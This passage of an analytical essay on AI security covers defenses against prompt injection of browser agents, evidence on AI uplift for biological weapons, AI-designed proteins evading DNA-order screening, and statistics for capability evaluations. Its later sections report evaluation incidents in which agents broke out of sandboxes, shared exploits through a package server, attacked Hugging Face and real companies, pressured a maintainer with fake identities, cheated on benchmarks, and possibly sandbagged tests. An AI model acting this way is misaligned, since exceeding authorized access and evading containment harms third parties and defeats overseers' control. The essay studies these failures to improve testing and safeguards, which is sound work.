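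Anthropic's strongest safeguards for its browser agent filter what the agent reads and also check what it is about to do, so they can block a dangerous action. An attack has to get past both layers. But an AI classifier makes the second check, so it can make mistakes too, and a text that fools one layer might also fool the other. Withholding a permission from the agent in the first place avoids this risk.

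Most useful agents need some risky permissions. An assistant that can't send email is of little use to someone who wants help answering it, and one that asks for approval of every message saves less time. But a company can limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. If a customer-service agent can refund at most $50 per order and $500 a day, the company loses at most $500 a day in refunds, however often an attacker hijacks it. If an agent can move files to a recycle bin but not empty it, someone can restore whatever it deletes.

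Splitting the work between two agents can also help. One reads outside email but can't open customer records, and the other can open the records but never sees the email. The attacker's instruction can still reach the second agent if the first passes along a summary that contains it, so the company has to restrict what passes between them, for example to an order number and a choice from a fixed list of requests.

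Even an agent with no power to act can pass a false statement to someone who can act. If injected instructions in an invoice lead the agent to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, an employee may make the payment. The company therefore needs a check outside the conversation, such as calling the supplier on a number it already has.

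## Biological weapons and biological defense

An attacker who emails a hostile instruction to an AI agent can send another one seconds later. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to work much more slowly, through a chain of physical steps that use up time, money and materials, and a mistake at one step may not show until several steps later. AI errors therefore set this attacker back far more than they set back a hacker. The effect of errors on biological defense varies more, because the search for a vaccine can succeed despite many failures, while the screening of DNA orders can fail if a single company is careless.

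### Why a wrong answer can waste weeks

When a model gives a hacker a command that doesn't work, the computer usually returns an error message at once. An experiment with living cells may run for days before anyone can tell that it has failed, and the failure often doesn't reveal its cause. The instructions may have been wrong, the materials may have spoiled, or the person may have followed good instructions clumsily. Someone who guesses the wrong cause may change something that was right. A plausible wrong answer from a model can therefore waste weeks, whereas an absurd one does little harm because nobody acts on it.

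Suppose a project has five steps, and each try at a step takes two weeks. The table shows how long the project takes on average if failures are visible after each step, so that only the failed step is repeated, and if they are visible only at the end, so that all five steps are repeated.

| Chance that each step works | Failures visible after each step | Failures visible only at the end |
|---|---|---|
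| 50% | 20 weeks | 320 weeks |
| 90% | 11 weeks | 17 weeks |

Late feedback delays the unreliable worker by almost six years and the reliable one by six weeks. If each try took a minute instead of two weeks, as it might in hacking, even the worst case in the table would take less than three hours.

The same figures suggest that this protection could disappear quickly. An improvement from 50% to 90% per step would cut the worst case from more than six years to four months.

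### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025.

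Their five tasks modeled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, and five without it did. The table compares these results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with a forecast by subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction).

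| Completed the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

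AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had it, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

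An improvement like this in one step can have almost no effect on how many people complete every step. Of the 42 people in the internet group who managed to grow cells, five completed the other two core tasks. If AI had raised the success rate for growing cells to 68.8% and changed nothing else, the share completing all three would have risen only from 6.6% to 8.2%. A trial would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. AI helped most with growing cells, which over half of the participants could do without it, and much less with the tasks that nearly everyone failed.

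Assembling DNA was one of those. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what careful handling or a healthy cell looks like.

In some respects the participants had it easier than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, and could try each task as often as time allowed. They also did the tasks separately, so a flawed product from one didn't ruin the next. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might already have some training.

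The models' age is a bigger reason for caution. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with the companies' safety filters turned off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By December 2026, most of these models were about a year and a half old.

### High scores on written questions

Models of the same generation helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

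The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Also, just ten people did all the written tests. But the result is too large for these weaknesses to explain, so the contrast with the laboratory trial needs another explanation.

One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about problems that come up in practical laboratory work. Each question includes several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with 21.6% for the experts.

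One wrong judgment makes the whole answer wrong, so each question is a small weakest-link problem, and the gap between the model's score and the experts' is larger than the gap in their accuracy on individual judgments. If each question had six statements and the judgments were independent, a score of 61% would mean that the model judged 92% of statements correctly, and the experts' 21.6% would mean that they judged 77% correctly. The model would still be clearly better, but it would get about one judgment in twelve wrong.

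The questions also make the model's task easier, because an expert has described the problem in the right terms and included the details that matter. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on this test, but their participants still struggled to get accurate answers about assembling DNA. Zhang and colleagues found that even on written problems, the models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

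Someone with a correct answer still has to carry it out correctly. A person can know exactly how to keep a sample clean and still contaminate it, and no written test measures this practical skill.

### What the latest system cards report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the research, that several AI companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025. The companies added them as a precaution because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, which found no significant effect but could not rule one out either.

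Anthropic has become more worried about skilled users. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological weapons but as still below its threshold for new ones. It said the judgment about new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already regards several models, including the later Mythos 5.1, as able to help people with only a basic technical background make known weapons. Its testing therefore concentrates on whether a model could replace rare experts or speed up their work.

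OpenAI's system card of November 17 rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High level and made small progress on those for the Critical level. Mowshowitz worries that a model that can tell when it is being tested might do badly on purpose. SecureBio's results were also mixed, with higher scores than GPT-6 Astra on some knowledge tests and lower scores on others, so a real lack of progress in biology is at least as likely as deliberate underperformance.

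OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without safeguards, using open-ended questions that an attacker without special knowledge might ask. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is reassuring about beginners looking for an idea, but less reassuring about a team that already has one and needs help carrying it out.

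### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, which gives defenders a chance to stop an attacker before any laboratory work begins.

AI tools that design proteins have made DNA screening harder, because they can propose a protein that should work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In a 2023 pilot, researchers used AI to generate alternative sequences for the toxin ricin and sent them to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening (The Tech, 2025). Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then studied the problem on a larger scale in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. Thousands of AI-generated variants got past the screening software. The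 researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, and in a second trial the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so we don't know how many of the 3% that still passed screening would have worked. A design that passes screening but does nothing is another wrong answer that looks plausible, and the attacker would discover late that it doesn't work.

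The protection provided by a 97% detection rate also depends on what happens after a detection. If every flagged order led to an investigation that stopped the buyer, the buyer would have a 3% chance of getting a dangerous sequence before being stopped. If only half did, the chance would be about 6%. But if companies turned the order down and told nobody, the buyer could keep trying, and the chance of success would rise with each attempt, as it does for a hacker on an unwatched network.

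Across companies, screening is a weakest-link system. Excellent software at the largest companies does little good if a buyer can order from one that doesn't screen. Each company also has a reason to avoid the expense, since most of the harm from a missed order would fall on other people. Varian's remedy for such systems is a minimum standard with a penalty for falling below it, which here would mean a legal duty to screen.

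Even if every company followed a screening standard, a gap would remain, because some laboratories make DNA on their own machines. James Diggans, who worked on the *Science* study, points out in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encouraged makers of these machines to screen their customers too. The aim is to have several layers of control.

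AI agents are already good at getting past commercial screening software, at least in tests. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of this ability, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The versions with full safeguards refused every request. An early version with the outer filters turned off refused only 2.1% of requests, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may find a way around the filters, and because some trusted customers may get access without them.

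### Vaccines, smallpox and surveillance

Vaccine development is largely a best-shot problem. If one vaccine works, it doesn't matter how many other candidates failed. Ten independent candidates with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, and thirty give 96%. An AI whose ideas are mostly wrong can therefore be useful to vaccine developers, although the same error rate could ruin an attacker's chain of experiments.

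This advantage is smaller than it looks, because testing a vaccine in people is slow and expensive. An AI that proposes a thousand candidates adds little if developers can test only ten. It would help more by choosing better candidates. If it raised the chance of success per tested candidate from 10% to 20%, ten tests would yield at least one working vaccine 89% of the time. Somebody would still have to manufacture and deliver the vaccine, and a failure at either step could leave people unprotected.

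Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, since the disease can return from any country where it survives. In the classic case, smallpox, some poor countries could not have eliminated the disease by themselves, so the campaign depended on help from others. International donors gave $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million, according to figures from the economist Scott Barrett in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The United States, the largest donor, saves enough on vaccination and health care to recover its contribution every 26 days.

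Even so, the campaign had trouble raising money and nearly failed, although its benefits worldwide were more than 400 times its costs. Unlike the hospital in the earlier example, which could not add to the clinic's effort, the smallpox donors could pay for work in countries that could not afford it. Governments or large DNA companies could do the same for screening by giving small companies the software and helping them check suspicious orders.

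Surveillance and public compliance are closer to a sum of efforts. Each additional clinic that reports unusual illnesses makes it likelier that someone notices an outbreak early, and each person who gets vaccinated or stays home when ill slows it down. If one infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, and a share *v* of people are immune, the number each case infects falls to

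*R(1 − v)*

and the outbreak shrinks once this is below 1. For a disease with an *R* of 3, that takes immunity in just over two thirds of the population. At 60%, each case infects 1.2 others, and after ten rounds of infection there are about six times as many new cases per round. At 70%, each case infects 0.9 others, and after ten rounds the number has fallen by about two thirds. Contributions add up, but the ones that carry the total past the threshold are worth the most.

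An AI system that reads hospital reports can miss a fifth of the cases and still show that the total is rising. False alarms are a greater problem than missed cases, as they are in network security, because serious outbreaks are rare. Containing an outbreak across countries is again partly a weakest-link problem, since a virus that one government fails to control can spread to other countries.

### Does biology favor the attacker?

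Bengio and colleagues cite the view that biology currently favors offense. Whether this is right depends largely on the stage of the attack.

Before a weapon exists, the attacker faces most of the difficulties. He has to complete a long series of steps in secret, without asking colleagues for advice or testing the result openly. Defenders can publish, share samples and run trials with volunteers. If the weapon is a contagious disease and the attacker manages to release it, the situation reverses. The disease spreads without further effort from him, while the defenders have to recognize it, develop a vaccine and persuade enough people to take it. Hacking often follows the opposite pattern, since breaking in can be easy and staying hidden afterward hard.

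So the view is convincing for the period after a release, but much less so for the work leading up to one. The novice trial can't settle whether biology favors offense, because it measured how much AI changed the attacker's chances. Biology could have favored offense before AI existed, and could still favor it if AI helped no one.

The trial also provides little evidence about skilled teams, who can catch many of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model's advice is right 70% of the time and a project depends on five pieces of advice. A beginner who follows all of it has a 17% chance of getting five correct answers. An expert who recognizes four out of five wrong answers, and asks again until one seems right, has a 66% chance with the same model. Experts also need less help, and there are far fewer of them. But a model's errors do least to stop them, which supports Anthropic's decision to concentrate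 on them.

Automated laboratories could weaken the protection further by making each try faster and removing human clumsiness. In the earlier example of a five-step project, a worker with a 50% chance of success per step needed 20 weeks if failures were visible after each step. If a machine could make each try in two days, the project would take 20 days. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* describes a step in this direction. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5's proposals for improving a standard laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. Because results came back after each round, a wrong proposal used up one round and could inform the next.

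According to Turner, the company Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The model had to plan the work, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes in a project that would have taken several weeks with real organisms. But the test was a simulation, so experiments could fail only in ways its designers had thought of. It also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

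Few attackers own a laboratory like that. Most would have to use somebody else's, and its owner could check customers and record what the machines do. This would create another weakest-link system like the one for DNA orders. Automated laboratories would also help vaccine developers, who can use them openly and test more candidates in the same time.

Even a low chance of success is hard to dismiss when a single success could do so much harm. The PaperCut attacker needed hundreds of break-ins to do much damage, and each victim could recover separately. Suppose that one in 10,000 attempts to make and release a contagious weapon succeeds, and that a success kills a million people. Each attempt then kills 100 people on average. Hong and colleagues estimated from pooled results on the three core tasks that AI makes completion about 1.3 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI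 made the whole project 1.3 times as likely to succeed, each attempt would kill another 30 people on average, and a trial with 153 participants would probably not detect the change.

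## What capability evaluations should measure

Capability evaluations test what an AI model could do for an attacker or a defender, usually before its release. Many report an average success rate, which can mislead even in a large trial because the same average can mean near-certain success for an attacker and probable failure for a defender. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time and each try is independent. An attacker who has ten tries and needs one success is almost certain to get it, since the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. A defender who needs ten successes in a row has a 35% chance.

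### Choosing the measure

The at-least-one rate fits an attack in which one success is enough, failures have little consequence for the attacker, and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. The every-time rate fits work that has to go right on each occasion with nobody checking, such as automatic responses on a live network.

For mass attacks, evaluations should measure a third thing, the success rate per dollar. Suppose one model breaks into an ordinary company 10% of the time at $10 a try, and another does so 60% of the time at $200 a try. An attacker who will take any victim should use the weaker model, since each victim costs $100 instead of $333. An attacker with only one try at a particular company should use the stronger one. If an expert must also spend $50 worth of time checking the result of each try, the costs per victim rise to $600 and $417, and the stronger model becomes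 cheaper for the mass attack too.

### Designing a test, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help criminals take over a particular hospital's network and demand a ransom. The figures in this example are invented.

The evaluator first describes the threat and its structure. The criminals have bought a stolen employee login, so they begin inside the network. They have to complete a chain of steps, but they can start again after a failure as long as nobody has noticed them.

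Next, the evaluator calculates how many tries the criminals could afford. If each try costs $100 and they will spend $10,000, they get 100 tries. The model takes over a test network without defenders in 60 of 100 runs, so at least one of 100 tries is practically certain to succeed.

The evaluator then estimates what the criminals lose when a run fails. A failed run that nobody notices costs them $100, but if the hospital detects them, it cancels the login and the attack is over. The test therefore has to record whether each failed run was detected.

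That requires active defenders, who can reset passwords and disconnect machines during the test. With a security team defending the network, the model takes it over in 8 of 100 runs, the team removes the model in 40, and the other 52 fail unnoticed. By the earlier formula for attacks that risk exposure, the criminals' chance of taking over the network before being detected is 8/(8 + 40), or about 17%. If they can buy a new login after each detection, their chance of succeeding at least once in five campaigns is about 60%.

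The evaluator also measures how much work it takes to check the model's reports. Suppose the model reports success in 16 of the runs, but only 8 of the reports are true. The criminals can check each one in a few minutes by logging in as an administrator, so the false reports hardly slow them down.

Last, the evaluator tests the same model as the hospital's defender, with limits on how much disruption the hospital can accept. This test has to include ordinary days as well as simulated attacks. If the model wrongly shuts down a clinical system on one ordinary day in 200, the hospital has an 84% chance of at least one such shutdown in a year. The hospital might let the model disconnect office laptops by itself, but not clinical systems.

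A 17% chance at a $2 million ransom is worth far more than $10,000, so these results would justify safeguards against misuse. The evaluator should test those safeguards over repeated tries too. Suppose they refuse nine tries in ten at random. Successes fall to 0.8% of tries, but detections also fall, to 4%, so their ratio stays the same. Over 100 tries, the criminals' chance of success drops only from 16.7% to 16.5%. If one refusal in five also got them permanently banned, it would drop to 3.5%. The average success rate per try would fall tenfold in both cases.

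### What a few runs can show

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run only about ten. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The last three results in the table match scores from AISI's test networks.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
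| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A model with a perfect score may still fail often. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed twelve times in a row about 2.5% of the time, the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% interval. Going from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 doubles the observed score, but two models that both have a true success rate of 45% would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

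Failures are even weaker evidence. A model that succeeds 25% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. An evaluator who saw those ten failures might call the model safe, but an attacker with twenty tries would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Retries also widen the uncertainty. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, the standard estimates of the at-least-one and every-time rates for *k* tries are

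*1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)* and *C(c, k)/C(n, k)*

For three successes in ten runs, the first formula estimates a 92% chance of at least one success in five tries. The simpler formula, *1 − (1 − p)^k*, gives 83% with *p* set to 30%, because it underestimates this chance on average when *p* is itself an estimate. But the interval for *p* is consistent with a chance anywhere from 29% to over 99%, so the number of runs matters much more than the choice of formula.

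If all *n* runs fail, the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 58,000 runs without a success, which is impractical for an attack that takes hours. Evaluators can learn more from each run by recording how many steps it completed, or by starting some runs partway along the chain to see whether the model can complete the later steps.

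### When nobody can recognize the right answer

A common objection to at-least-one scores is that they exaggerate the danger if the attacker, who has no answer key, can't tell which try worked. In the earlier example, a model that was right 5% of the time had a 92% chance of giving at least one right answer in fifty tries. If the attacker can act on only five of those answers and must pick them at random, the chance of including a right one is 23%. If the attacker can act on only one, the chance is 5%, the same as if the model had answered once.

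The objection is stronger in biology, where a wrong answer can waste weeks, than in hacking, where the target's response often shows which attempt worked. Even without such a signal, an attacker can ask the model the same question many times and look for agreement, since correct answers are more likely to match than wrong ones. This method fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Evaluators can address the objection by having the model, or a person without the answer key, choose which answers to use, and scoring only those. The gap between this score and the ordinary at-least-one rate measures how much protection the attacker's uncertainty provides.

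### METR's time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research non-profit METR, estimates how long a task can be before an AI agent's success rate falls to 80% or 50%. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It runs each agent six times on each task, and most of the tasks are in software.

An 80% success rate is high enough for most attackers but too low for much defensive work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed 99% of the time, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, though it would be far shorter. In the curve METR fits, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles.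 If a model had a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, its 99% horizon on that curve would be about three minutes.

A 50% success rate also hides the strong correlation between tries at the same task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each try at the mixed tasks, it would succeed at least once in four tries on 65% of all the tasks and all four times on 35%. If it had an independent 50% chance on each try at every task, those figures would be 94% and 6%.

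METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. It warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

Cheating makes the uncertainty worse. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if runs in which it cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. How to score a cheating run depends on the threat. An attacker could use an unintended shortcut that also works on real systems, but not a trick that only exploits the test's scoring.

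AISI uses an 80% horizon for narrow hacking tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and models released that spring exceeded that trend. AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. But a real attacker can buy more tokens, so a test of what the model could do for that attacker needs a much higher token limit.

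### The gap between best and worst

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get at least one of 16 answers right, and how often it would get all 16 right, if it had four tries at each variant in a family.

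| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Scores that require at least one correct answer differ little between the strongest and weakest models. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals account for 4.4 points of that gap.

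GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect all-16 score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it got wrong in only some runs. Asking again can help only with questions the model sometimes gets right.

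These scores can't measure how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. The questions also have little to do with security. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses a stricter standard, the hardest set of questions on which a model makes no mistakes. Even a perfect score on 200 questions, though, is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.8%.

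Security evaluators could publish the number of successes for each task, instead of only an average. Readers could then estimate how often a model would succeed at least once, or every time, in any number of tries up to the number of runs.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks describe levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but they tend not to say how often the model must succeed. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model could help people with a basic technical background make known biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model High for hacking if, among other things, it could automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It set no minimum success rate.

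Leaving out the number gives a company room for judgment, which has some value because tests differ so much in difficulty. But a model that completes such an attack once in 200 tries could then be judged either above or below the threshold. That model is dangerous against an unwatched network, where an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A clearer threshold would specify a budget and a kind of target, such as at least a 10% chance of taking over a monitored company network for $10,000.

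System cards are inconsistent in how they cover repeated tries, as their prompt injection results show. A company that expects persistent attackers needs to know how the attack success rate grows with the number of tries.

Evaluations that find no violations should also report the number of runs. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra's result came from 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it came from 10,000 runs, the upper limit would be about 0.03%, and a company that ran 100,000 such tests might still see thirty violations.

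### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI built that test after an accident. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators switch off safeguards, set hard tasks and allow many long runs. During such tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organizations' systems. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

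OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. Agents inside OpenAI were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploit-writing tasks, in an environment without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package server, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They also used the server as a message board to share discoveries. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks.

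Most of these agents already had the right answer. They had read the public version of the scoring code and thought they also had to prove they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version didn't check that. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without gaining any points. So failing to recognize success can make an autonomous agent more dangerous, even though it makes an ordinary attacker less effective.

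Other incidents involved Irregular, which tests models for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An older model, Opus 4.7, continued after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

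Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during Irregular's tests. It guessed passwords in one case and used publicly posted credentials in the others, and it stopped once it identified the companies as real. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company and changed its internal systems.

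AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

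### Running the tests safely

Containment is a weakest-link problem in capability evaluations, because each run gives the model another chance to do harm and one failure can be enough. Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 runs would cause about four incidents on average. Four of the six runs involved the same scenario and hit the same company, so one setup mistake caused much of the harm.

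Monitoring has a base-rate problem because real incidents are rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The models' assigned task was hacking, so ordinary monitoring tools also flagged their legitimate work. If one run in 10,000 involves an incident and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Blocking connections to anything outside the test avoids this problem, but only if the models can't get around the block.

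Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since attackers have it. AISI now plans to require a justification for each use of open internet access and to add narrower network controls and live monitoring. But even narrow access can let agents escape, as OpenAI's did through a server meant only for installing software.

Impossible tasks make matters worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's agents also had faulty instructions that made the intended task look impossible, though others misbehaved with correct ones. Evaluators can check in advance that each task has a solution, and they can let agents report that they are stuck without treating this as worse than any other failure. OpenAI (2026) also noted that AISI's instructions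 named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

Shared discoveries also make the usual confidence intervals too narrow, because runs that help each other are not independent. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Evaluators who want to know what a group of cooperating agents can do should test that deliberately and count the whole group as one run.

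Some safeguards can stay on without changing the result much. Evaluators have to turn off a refusal filter to measure what the model can do without it, but a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and alerts staff doesn't make the agent less capable. OpenAI had not applied its monitors to these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring in all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

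The incidents also provide some evidence that test results carry over to the real world. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the long attacks AISI had measured on simulated networks were also possible in real settings. Hugging Face's active defenders detected and stopped the intrusion, but by then the agents had taken credentials and some private data. A test that recorded only whether the defenders removed the intruder would have counted this as a successful defense, so evaluators also need to record what the agent took or changed before it was removed.
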